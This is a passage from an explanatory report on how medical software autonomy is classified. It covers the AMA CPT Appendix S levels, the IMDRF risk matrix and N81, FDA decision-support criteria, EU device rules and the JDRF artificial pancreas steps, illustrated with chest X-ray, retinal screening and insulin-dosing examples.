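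Off-label use is the easier test for this view. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a second Danish study, in which Plesner and his co-authors tested a commercial program for rule-out use, which its approval did not cover, on the X-rays of 1,961 patients. For the test, the vendor put the program's 85 separate predictions on a common scale and used the highest as the score for how likely the image was to contain anything remarkable. The program worked well in this role. If a hospital used it this way with real patients, the level on the label would still indicate that a radiologist was present when one no longer was. A defender of product levels can reply, without contradiction, that the level has not changed and the hospital is breaking the rules. The Royal College's draft likewise warns against "scope creep".

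Local settings are more difficult because they can change the software's effect without changing its position in the workflow. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the Danish researchers' results at three thresholds. The last two columns apply those results to the illustration's 900 normal and 100 abnormal images, treating "unremarkable" as normal.

| Sensitivity setting | Unremarkable images cleared | Normal images cleared per 1,000 | Abnormal images missed per 1,000 |
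|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 220 | 0.1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 424 | 1 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 474 | 2 |

Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one nearly doubles the work the software takes over. Moving from there to the least strict setting clears only 50 more normal images and doubles the misses. At all three settings the software missed fewer critical findings than the original radiology reports, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Plesner attributed this to the radiologists' knowledge of the clinical situation, and concluded that software issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. All three settings would have the same autonomy level, although the choice between them would matter a great deal to a hospital.

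ChestLink's three stages are a greater problem for assigning levels to products, because supervised operation is a recommended part of using the product. Under SAE's rule for prototypes, the level would be the same throughout, as in Utah's pilot. That works if every hospital eventually moves on to the autonomous stage. But a hospital that stays with preliminary reports permanently has a radiologist review every image, and Sectra advertises this choice for its *Oxipit CXR Suite* as "a flexible path from decision support to full autonomy". Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre where the software reads chest X-rays first overnight and the doctor reads them first when residents are learning.

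Giving each mode of a radiology product its own level, as SAE does with the features of a car, is only a partial solution, because a hospital can change how roles are divided between the radiologist and the software by changing which images reach the worklist. In a car, the manufacturer builds the division of roles into each feature.

National law can also affect how much authority the software has. Hardian Health pointed out that a CE mark certifies a product as safe and effective without making every use of it lawful, and that European and British radiation rules require a trained human to evaluate an X-ray. That reading may not hold in every country, but a hospital can own software approved for autonomous reporting and still need a radiologist to review the X-rays. Intended use is therefore best understood as an upper limit on the authority a hospital may properly give the software, while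 the workflow determines how much it has.

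## The American billing taxonomy for medical software

Doctors in the United States use a five-character code to identify each service they bill to an insurer. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the set of more than 11,000 codes, called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Since January 2022, CPT has included Appendix S, which classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous and divides the autonomous class into three levels.

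CPT, a billing code set, came to define autonomy because its codes describe a physician's work. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) lists the factors that determine what this work is worth: time, skill and physical effort, mental effort and judgment, and stress over possible harm to the patient. Software that does part of the work makes it harder to value. An insurer might pay a physician for analysis that a program did, or have no way to pay for the program because no physician was involved. Software can also add to the physician's work if its output is complicated. Frank and his co-authors belonged to the AMA workgroup that wrote Appendix S to describe the "work done by machines" in relation to the physician's. The CPT Editorial Panel, the physician-led body that decides on codes, accepted it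 in September 2021.

The retinal screening program IDx-DR was one of the workgroup's cases. Its code, 92229, originally described the analysis as "automated" because the code set had no precedent for "autonomous". The panel changed the word to "autonomous" in February 2022. Frank and colleagues thought "automated" suggested a labour-saving routine, such as software that measures volumes on every chest CT whether or not the patient needs it. One of the colleagues, Michael Abràmoff, was affiliated with IDx-DR's manufacturer and helped to write the definition that the product meets.

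CPT also sorts codes into categories, whose numerals do not indicate autonomy. Category I is for established services with documented efficacy. Category III, which contains most AI codes, is for emerging services. Category III codes are temporary and have no standard valuation, so each insurer decides what to pay, according to the AMA's *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026). A code in either category makes a service easier to bill but does not guarantee payment.

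### What the panel changed in 2026

In May 2026 the panel accepted a revision of Appendix S that takes effect in January 2027. In the table, the older wording follows AMA's *Appendix S*, as printed in the 2025 code book, and the newer wording follows AMA's *CPT Appendix S*. "Clinician" stands for the AMA's "physician or other qualified health care professional".

| Class or level | 2022 wording | 2026 revision |
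|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Machine detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions; clinician interprets and reports | Output provides relevant data without a derived parameter, interpretation or conclusion; clinician interprets and reports |
| Augmentative | Machine analyses or quantifies data to give a clinically meaningful output; clinician interprets and reports | Output is a parameter different in kind from the input, such as a risk score, without an independent interpretation |
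| Autonomous | Machine interprets data and draws clinically meaningful conclusions without concurrent clinician involvement | Software derives parameters and generates clinically meaningful interpretations without concurrent clinician involvement |
| Autonomous Level I | Offers options for diagnosis or management; clinician must act to implement them | Recommends a definitive diagnosis or specific management; clinician implements or rejects the recommendation |
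| Autonomous Level II | Initiates options, with an alert or opportunity for override; clinician may have to act to implement them | Recommends management and allows a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it happens |
| Autonomous Level III | Initiates management; clinician must take the initiative to contest it | Initiates management, which continues unless a clinician intervenes; clinician oversees and reviews performance |

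According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had trouble telling assistive software from augmentative software, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves. The panel replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" throughout, as a more accurate and inclusive term. The class now depends on the output and its role in care, rather than on the work the machine does for the physician.

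The panel also defined a derived parameter as a quantitative or categorical output, such as an index, a score or a classification. Software that produces one is more than assistive, but it counts as augmentative only if the output goes beyond adding, averaging or measuring the input. An output is "clinically meaningful" if documentation shows that it contributes to the patient's management. In 2022 Frank and colleagues had left this to the judgment of a "prudent physician". Under the revision, a score should also be validated, either by matching a measure already in clinical use or, if the score is new, by having a demonstrated effect on how patients are managed.

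A third definition, of "automatically", works less well because the word now refers only to how the algorithm gets from input to output. At Level III the software "automatically initiates" treatment, which happens after the output, so the definition does not cover the use of the word that matters most to a patient.

The wording of Level II changed only slightly, but the change matters in practice. The 2022 text required an alert or a chance to override but did not specify when, so an alert after the event could arguably have been enough. The clinician must now be able to stop the action beforehand. It is still unclear how long a "reasonable" opportunity must last. Ten minutes might be enough on an intensive care ward but too short for a family doctor with a full waiting room.

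### When a clinician can object

The three autonomous levels in Appendix S depend almost entirely on how a clinician can override the software, a subject that none of SAE's five questions covers. At CPT Level I, nothing happens to the patient unless a clinician accepts the recommendation. At CPT Level II, the action goes ahead unless a clinician stops it in time. At CPT Level III, the action has already begun, and a clinician who disagrees has to interrupt it.

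The label "autonomous" therefore applies at a much lower level of automation than a reader of J3016 would expect. At CPT Level I, the software interprets the data alone but only gives advice, an arrangement Shujaat calls "advisory". Even CPT Level III, the highest level, requires clinicians to oversee the software, typically over several interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals, a duty that a passenger in an SAE Level 4 vehicle does not have. Appendix S also has no equivalent of the operational design domain or of fallback, and no level requires the software to detect its own failures or reach a safe state.

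In Utah's prescription pilot, the software's CPT level depends on the timing of review. In Phase 1, a physician approves renewals beforehand, so the software is Level I. In Phase 2, review comes only afterwards. Level II would have been defensible for this phase under the 2022 wording, but under the revision the software would go straight from Level I to Level III, because nobody has a chance to stop a renewal first.

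### A retinal screen, a risk score and an insulin dose

Classifying a service under the revised text takes up to three steps. The first is to check whether the output includes a derived parameter, and the second is to check whether the software interprets it without a clinician. If it does, the third is to establish what a clinician must do before the recommendation takes effect, or can still do to prevent it.

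IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, sorts patients into those with and without more than mild retinopathy, which is a categorical parameter. It is autonomous because it interprets the images without a clinician and recommends either referral or another test in 12 months. The AMA's table of examples in the 2025 code book lists its billing code, 92229, as autonomous but does not assign a level. CPT Level I fits best, because a referral happens only if the physician arranges it.

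That level assumes the physician can judge whether to reject the recommendation, and Shujaat Level 2 raises the same difficulty. The level could also change without any change to the software. If a clinic's booking system sent every referral unless a doctor cancelled it, the service would look like CPT Level II. The text is unclear on whether the clinic's system counts as part of the software's output.

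**Coronary risk score.** Code 0993T covers an assessment of cardiac risk based on the fat around blood vessels on a heart CT scan and clinical facts about the patient. The risk estimate is a derived parameter, different in kind from the image. The code's official description, which AAPC reproduces, includes interpretation and a report by a physician or other qualified professional. The service is therefore augmentative, the term used in the description, and has no level because only the autonomous class has levels.

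The boundary between assistive and augmentative software is still blurred. Under the revised text, a "risk score" is augmentative, but assistive software may use phrases such as "risk for" and "likelihood of". In 2022, the likelihood of a disease process was an example of an autonomous conclusion. Existing codes do not resolve this, since 0764T and 0765T describe a "risk-based assessment" from an electrocardiogram as assistive. AMA's *Proposed Panel Agenda* (2026) for September includes a similar proposal for an "assistive" analysis that determines the presence and severity of coronary artery disease. A grade of severity looks very much like a categorical parameter, which would make the software augmentative. The boundary between augmentative and autonomous software is easier to see. If a program that produces a risk score also interpreted the score by itself and recommended a particular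 drug, it would be autonomous at CPT Level I.

Hygieia (2022) announced two codes for software such as its d-Nav, which calculates and adjusts insulin doses. Code 0740T describes a "remote, autonomous algorithm-based recommendation system". The software turns a quantitative parameter, the dose, into a recommendation without a clinician, so it clearly belongs in the autonomous class.

The level is unclear because the definitions mention only clinicians, and here the patient injects the insulin. Coding Ahead, a coding guide, describes patients who follow the suggested doses while the system collects data for 30 days, during which a clinician may review the data and make adjustments. This resembles CPT Level I if the patient's decision counts as acceptance, but no clinician accepts or rejects each dose, as that level requires. The clinician's occasional review is closer to CPT Level III, although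 the software does not deliver the insulin. A pump that adjusted its own output would fit Level III much better.

### From one code to 43

The AMA counted one AI code when Appendix S came before the panel in 2021. By June 2026 the panel had accepted 43 across code years 2021 to 2028, fewer than one in 250 of all CPT codes. In September 2026 the AMA again gave a total of 43, after ten additions in the 2027 edition. The two totals seem to cover different periods, and the AMA does not explain why they match.

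The starting figure of one also makes the growth look steeper than it was. Codes for computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a scan, already existed when the workgroup met, and Frank and colleagues used several of them as examples of assistive services. The AMA's count appears to include only codes the panel has classified under the taxonomy.

Neither announcement gives a breakdown by class. The word "autonomous" has appeared in the descriptions of at least three codes, 92229 and the two insulin codes, 0740T and 0741T. Augmentative codes are more common among recent additions. AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* (2025) lists seven AI codes for the 2025 edition, and all are augmentative. AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that at its May 2026 meeting the panel accepted augmentative analyses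 of pancreatic, breast and prostate cancer tissue and rejected AI services for identifying heart attacks and for scoring the risk of malignancy from images.

A service that involves no physician work fits poorly into a code set built to describe physician work. The AMA's digital medicine committee has proposed a separate framework, Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses, for software that produces medically actionable results with no physician directly involved. The law firm HLC warns in *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services* that insurers might refuse to pay for services under a new code set. Insurers initially rejected Category III codes as experimental, and changing this took years of advocacy.

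### Several questions in one ladder

The blog Discoveries in Health Policy has been the taxonomy's most persistent critic. Its post *AMA's Appendix S* (2026) argues that the three classes are unstable because they combine several axes of classification, so that even a simple three-question decision tree fails. The post proposes starting again with three neutrally named classes, defined by mutually exclusive rules and tested on real cases before publication, and recording the degree of human control separately.

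The criticism is largely right. The step from assistive to augmentative depends on the form of the output, the step to autonomous depends on who interprets it, and the levels within autonomous depend on when a clinician can object. The revision makes classification depend on evidence as well. A program that produces a new risk score with no documented effect on patient management is not assistive, because it derives a parameter, or augmentative, because its output is not clinically meaningful. Code 1043T, for a magnetic resonance test that measures fat and other properties of the liver, is also awkward to classify. The test's report is generated automatically and needs no further professional interpretation, yet the code's description does not label it autonomous, assistive or augmentative.

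*AMA CPT* (2026), from the same blog, objects that the AMA classifies AI without defining it. The panel's reason is that the term "AI" is neither sufficient nor necessary to describe the clinical use of any product. This is reasonable for billing, because an insurer needs to know what a service does and how much work it leaves the physician, whatever technique the software uses. Frank and colleagues also wanted words that users would find intuitive and codes that could be told apart.

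Those aims explain why the panel chose three familiar words, but not why "autonomous" has to cover both a recommendation that a doctor may ignore and a treatment that continues until a doctor stops it. The AMA expects the terms to help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs, but "autonomous" is of little use for this without the level, which the descriptions of 92229 and 0740T do not give. The numerals are also confusing because *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a proposal for paying for diagnostic software, borrows the AMA's three classes and renumbers them, so that its Level I is assistive.

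## The international risk matrix for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a framework for medical software in September 2014, years before the AMA wrote its taxonomy. The framework sorts software by how much depends on its information being right. *Software as a Medical Device* (document N12) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

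N12 places each product in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on the patient's condition and on what the software's information is for.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious decline. In a serious condition, good treatment prevents lasting harm or an unnecessary biopsy, but it is not normally urgent. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

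Information "treats or diagnoses" if it leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it helps a clinician to treat or diagnose, sorts patients by urgency, or identifies early signs of disease. It "informs" management if it only lists options or gathers data.

Each step down or to the right lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. Software that lists options for a critically ill patient therefore falls in the same category as software that diagnoses a minor complaint. IMDRF gives no calculation for this equivalence. It compares the categories to the protection classes for lasers, which indicate a level of impact. The categories are not regulatory classes, and IMDRF leaves each country to decide what controls to impose.

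### Placing three products

IMDRF illustrates the matrix with about twenty products. One program analyses brain images from patients with acute stroke to distinguish a blocked artery from a bleed. The condition counts as critical because the patient may die and the right treatment depends on a fast answer. The program's output counts as diagnostic because doctors act on it at once. Together, these two classifications put the program in Category IV.

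Another product calculates how much insulin a patient with diabetes needs at a meal, based on the carbohydrates, the current blood glucose and any planned exercise. IMDRF treats the condition as serious because the decision is not normally urgent enough to threaten life. The calculator aids treatment, so it drives management and belongs in Category II. But under N12, a serious condition counts as critical when lay users use the software without support from specialised professionals, so a calculator intended for patients with no such support would move up to Category III.

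The third product sends a cardiac rehabilitation patient's heart rate, walking speed and location to a server, where a professional monitors them. The condition is again serious, but the data trigger no immediate action, so the product only informs clinical management and is in Category I.

Other products are harder to place. N12 lists screening under diagnosis but the detection of early signs under driving management, so a retinal screening program could be in Category III or II. IMDRF's examples are not fully consistent either. IMDRF places a risk score for stroke and heart disease in Category II as software that informs management of a critical condition. But it then explains that the score detects early signs of a condition that is not time-critical, which fits driving management of a serious condition. Both cells are Category II, so the inconsistency does not change the result.

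### Category and autonomy compared

Two of IMDRF's Category III products differ greatly in autonomy. One is an app that listens through a phone's microphone for interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. It detects the problem and acts on it with nobody awake to check. The other photographs a skin lesion and tracks its growth, which supplements the other information a healthcare provider uses to judge whether the lesion is malignant. By analogy with Festor's scale, the breathing app is at Level 4 and the lesion monitor is at Level 1.

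The app treats a serious condition, while the lesion monitor aids the diagnosis of a critical one. They share a category because the app's more significant role offsets the lower severity of the condition it treats.

Software with the same autonomy can also fall into different categories. One program analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm. Like the lesion monitor, it provides evidence and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician, so it is also at Festor Level 1. But it is in Category II, because IMDRF regards the rhythm disorder as serious and a possible skin cancer as critical.

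A risk category covers only how serious the harm could be if the information is wrong, while an autonomy level covers only who might notice the error. A doctor can check the lesion monitor's output against her own examination, but an episode that the sleep app misses may go unnoticed all night.

The matrix can put uses with very different amounts of human review in the same category, as the earlier example of a chest X-ray classifier in four workflow positions shows. The classifier drives clinical management when it is a second reader or queue sorter, and it diagnoses when it is a rule-out reader or sole reader. If the condition is critical, the first two uses are in Category III and the other two are in Category IV. But in that example, a radiologist still saw most of the images in rule-out use and none when the software was the sole reader.

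### Traces of human review in N12

IMDRF considered human review. N12 lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect an error among the things that affect patient safety, but states that considerations outside the two main factors do not influence the category.

The definitions still partly account for human review of the output. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in Category IV, one above the monitor that supplements a provider's own judgment. The definition of a critical condition refers to time pressure that could affect the user's ability to reflect on the output, and the definitions of the other two conditions refer to the user's ability to detect wrong recommendations. Similarly, the rule for lay users raises the category when no specialist is there to help.

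The matrix also excludes software that drives or controls a hardware device, such as the program that runs an infusion pump or the closed-loop control in a pacemaker. Therefore, much of the software that treats patients without waiting for a command has no N12 category.

### Four degrees of autonomy in N81

In January 2025, IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which supplements N12 and also covers software inside hardware devices. It lists 15 features that a manufacturer should consider describing, including the degree of autonomy. The last column of the table gives the closest level on Festor's scale.

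| N81 degree | How the output takes effect | Nearest Festor level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision | 1 |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop it | 2 |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user only in some cases | 3 |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without any user intervention | 4 |

N81's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. This rule-out example describes ChestLink better than any level of the radiology scale does.

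In a longer example, software searches electronic health records for people with prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes. If a patient's score exceeds a threshold, a clinician reviews the case and decides on further tests. No clinician reviews cases below the threshold, so there is a "human in the loop" for some patients but not for those the software wrongly passes over. IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it.

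N81 also warns against assuming that involving a clinician always makes software safer. In another example, a program shows patients with heart failure the trends from their wearable monitors. Giving their doctors access adds expertise, but the program must then convey the same information properly to two very different groups of users.

None of this changes a product's N12 category. IMDRF offers the 15 features as background for whatever classification a country uses. It doubts that rigid categories are always possible or helpful.

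### The FDA's test of independent review

Under US law, human review matters at an earlier stage, when the FDA determines whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This version dates from 29 January and replaced one from three weeks earlier.

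1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading.
3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

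The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in validation. The output should also show which of the patient's data are missing or unexpected.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because its users have no time to read an explanation. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate one that predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

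Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the 2022 guidance had a similar limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion and that the FDA's approach has not changed. The law firm adds that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The test requires only that a professional be able to review a recommendation, so software does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion unread. Careful review also does not exempt software that fails another criterion. For example, a program that analyses images remains a device even if three specialists check each result.

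The FDA's test and the IMDRF matrix can therefore rank products in opposite orders. IMDRF places a risk score for stroke and heart disease in Category II, and it places a program that analyses eye images to guide the next test for astigmatism in Category I. The FDA would regulate the astigmatism program because it analyses images, but might not regulate the risk score.

### Rules 11 and 22 in Europe

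The European Union sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Devices in higher classes must meet stricter safety and performance requirements, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro* explains. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, may also have to assess the device before it goes on sale.

ChestLink is in Class IIb under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Like the rows of the IMDRF matrix, Rule 11 concerns the possible harm to the patient. Having a doctor check the software's output does not lower its class.

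Rule 22 is much closer to an autonomy criterion. It puts a powered therapeutic device in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators, which measure, decide and treat. Rule 22 does not apply to a program that reports X-rays without a radiologist, because the program is not a therapeutic device.

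The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), dated 16 December, would amend Rule 11. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the change is meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid placing software in needlessly high classes.

Lawyers disagree about how much difference this would make. Covington thinks more software could fall into Class I and avoid assessment by a notified body. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also expects some software to move to a lower class. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in at least Class IIa.

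The proposal will become law only if both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree to it. The Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Such rules would make the hospital responsible for review, whatever the product's class.

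### Whether the matrix needs a third axis

Regulators could add autonomy to the matrix as a third axis. The argument for doing so is that the harm from an error depends partly on whether anyone can catch it in time. With N81's four degrees of autonomy, the nine cells would become 36, and the sleep app and the lesion monitor could be in different categories. Bitterman and her co-authors meant their autonomy scale to inform regulation, and the Royal College of Radiologists wants the required evidence to increase with autonomy.

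The opposing view is that the intended use already covers autonomy. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. N81's model statement of intended use ends by describing how the output fits into the clinical workflow and contributes to the final decision. A regulator can tell from such a statement, as in ChestLink's case, whether a clinician reviews the output.

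This works for a regulator that has the whole application, but it is less useful to a hospital that knows only the category. The elements of N81's statement are also optional, so a manufacturer can describe the workflow vaguely.

A third axis would have problems of its own. IMDRF recommends categorising software before taking risk controls into account, and clinician review is often such a control. If review lowered the category, a manufacturer could lower it by including a reviewer in the intended use, even if that person had to approve hundreds of results without time to read them. The axis would also partly duplicate the existing distinction between diagnosing and aiding a diagnosis. The stroke program is already in Category IV, the highest, so removing its human reviewer could not raise its category unless regulators created a fifth.

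Stating the degree of autonomy beside the category would be simpler. The sleep app would be labelled "Category III, autonomous" and the lesion monitor "Category III, non-autonomous". Regulators would not have to decide how much human review offsets a more dangerous disease, and a hospital could see what is at stake and whether it must provide a reviewer.

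## The artificial pancreas and its six steps

Europe's Rule 22 covers closed-loop systems, including insulin pumps that adjust their own dose, but the IMDRF matrix leaves them out. People with diabetes wear these pumps day and night, usually with no clinician nearby. The field has had a staged scale since 2009, more than four years before SAE published J3016, so the scale was not modelled on the driving levels.

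It came from the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation (JDRF), a charity now called Breakthrough T1D that funds research on type 1 diabetes. People with this disease lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma or death.

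### Three parts and a slow drug

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin. The algorithm, which may run on the pump or on a phone, calculates a dose from the readings, and the pump delivers it under the skin. Pumps give insulin as a steady background flow (the basal rate) and as larger single doses (boluses) for meals and for correcting high glucose.

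*Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) describes three main types of algorithm. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the user's metabolism to forecast glucose and choose a dose. A proportional-integral-derivative controller responds to how far glucose is from its target, how that difference has added up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Fuzzy logic, which is less common, applies rules that imitate an experienced clinician.

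All three have to work with a drug that acts slowly. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work 10 to 15 minutes after delivery, peaks at 40 to 60 minutes and can last four to six hours. A driver who brakes too hard can release the pedal, but a pump that has delivered too much insulin cannot remove it. It can only stop delivering more and alert the user, who may have to eat something sugary.

### The steps from suspension to several hormones

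JDRF's road map dates from 2009, according to the review *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. The steps below follow the list in *New technologies for diabetes*.

| JDRF step | What the system does | What the user still does about insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low-glucose suspension | Stops insulin for a set time if glucose is low and the user does not respond to the alarm | Makes all other dosing decisions |
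| 2, predictive suspension | Reduces or stops insulin when it predicts low glucose | Makes all other dosing decisions |
| 3, minimising lows and highs | Also gives more insulin when it predicts high glucose | Sets the usual doses, including those for meals |
| 4, hybrid closed loop | Keeps adjusting insulin to hold glucose at a target | Gives a bolus for each meal |
| 5, fully automated, insulin only | Gives all the insulin | Nothing by hand |
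| 6, fully automated, several hormones | Gives insulin and another hormone, such as glucagon, which raises glucose | Nothing by hand |

At JDRF Step 3, the system is designed only to keep glucose within a safe range, while at Step 4 it targets a particular value, according to ACEP Now's *Researchers Make Progress Developing Artificial Pancreas*. Step 4 is called "hybrid" because the user has to announce meals, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate.

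Medtronic, an American device company, sold the first product at three of the steps: the MiniMed Paradigm Veo at Step 1 in 2009, the MiniMed 640G at Step 2 in 2015 and the MiniMed 670G at Step 4 in 2016.

### A control decision in numbers

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by about 40 mg/dL, her basal rate is 0.8 units an hour, and two units from her dinner bolus are still active. The table shows two possible readings that evening, with predictions that extend the current trend in a straight line.

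| | Falling glucose | Rising glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Current glucose | 115 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL |
| Trend | Down 1 mg/dL a minute | Up 1 mg/dL a minute |
| Predicted in 30 minutes | 85 mg/dL | 230 mg/dL |
| Insulin still active | 2 units | 2 units |
| Action | Suspend the basal rate | Give 1 more unit |

*Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the condition in children and adolescents, describes the 640G rule that the table applies to the falling reading. The pump suspends insulin when glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the algorithm predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. With a low limit of 70 mg/dL, the thresholds are 140 mg/dL now and 90 mg/dL in 30 minutes, and the woman's readings meet both. If she does nothing, the pump resumes the programmed rate after at most two hours.

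Suspending basal insulin may not be enough, and she might still have to eat. The two active units can still lower her glucose by 80 mg/dL, to 35, if nothing else raises it. A two-hour suspension withholds 1.6 units, which would eventually leave her glucose 64 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be, but most of this benefit would come after the dinner insulin had taken effect.

For the rising reading, a simplified hybrid controller with a target of 110 mg/dL has to lower the predicted glucose of 230 mg/dL by 120, which takes three units of insulin. The straight-line prediction ignores two units from earlier doses that have yet to act, so the controller subtracts them and gives one. Without that subtraction, she would have five units still to act, enough to lower her glucose from 230 to 30 mg/dL. Commercial algorithms make more elaborate forecasts, and many are trade secrets.

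### Trials of suspension and hybrid control

*The Artificial Pancreas in 2016* (Kovatchev, Tamborlane and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in the ASPIRE trial, pumps that suspended insulin at a low glucose threshold reduced night-time hypoglycaemia by 38% without raising HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two or three months. The HbA1c result addresses the concern that stopping insulin could leave glucose too high for the rest of the night.

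Predictive suspension should do better than threshold suspension because it gives the slow insulin time to wear off. AJMC's *Multiple Teams Move to Testing Phase of the Artificial Pancreas* (2015) describes a study in which predictive suspension reduced hypoglycaemia by 26.7%, compared with 5.3% for threshold suspension, and shortened the average episode from 101 minutes to 58. The study involved only 22 patients and relied partly on computer modelling. Its 5.3% for threshold suspension is also far below ASPIRE's 38%, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it.

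The evidence for JDRF Step 4 is stronger. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to spend six months using either the hybrid system Control-IQ or a sensor and a pump that did not adjust insulin automatically. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* reports that Control-IQ users gained an average of 2.6 hours a day in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, while the other group's time in range did not change. Because both groups had a sensor and a pump, the automation probably accounts for most of the gain.

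Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, and all participants completed the trial. The researchers did not monitor the systems remotely, which made the conditions closer to everyday life. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis because of a fault in the equipment that carries insulin from the pump to the body. A dosing algorithm cannot correct this kind of fault.

### Insulin without meal announcements

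Meals are the main obstacle to JDRF Step 5. Hybrid systems keep the meal bolus to compensate for the delay in insulin's action, as *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* explains. If the user doesn't announce a meal, the algorithm has to infer it from rising glucose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals and found that detection took 25 to 40 minutes. Insulin takes another 40 to 60 minutes to peak, so its strongest effect would come 65 to 100 minutes after the meal began, compared with 40 to 60 minutes for a bolus given at the first bite.

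The algorithms detected a median of 88% of meals, with a precision of 93%, so about seven in 100 detections were false alarms that could trigger unneeded insulin. Much of the evidence came from simulations.

Rather than wait for manufacturers to solve the problem, some people with diabetes wrote open-source software that controls ordinary pumps. Users of one such algorithm, OpenAPS, found that they could stop announcing meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, and one of its authors is affiliated with OpenAPS.

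The longest trial described, CLOSE-IT, tested the software in adults with type 1 diabetes. Everyone announced meals for 12 weeks, and then a randomly chosen half stopped for another 12 weeks while the rest continued. In preliminary results, glucose was in range 66% of the time for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better for those who stopped. Even a loss of 6.2 points, about an hour and a half a day, might be acceptable to someone who finds carbohydrate counting exhausting or often forgets it.

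In January 2026, according to Lal and colleagues, several manufacturers were testing systems for use without meal announcements, but none had regulatory clearance for it. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the first human trial of one such algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in which 24 adults went through three consecutive three-week phases with different meal-announcement rules. HCPLive's *MiniMed Vivera Algorithm* (2026) reports that their glucose was in range more than 70% of the time even when they didn't announce meals. This result justifies a larger trial, but a few weeks with 24 people show little about everyday use. In November 2026, MiniMed (2026), formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational.

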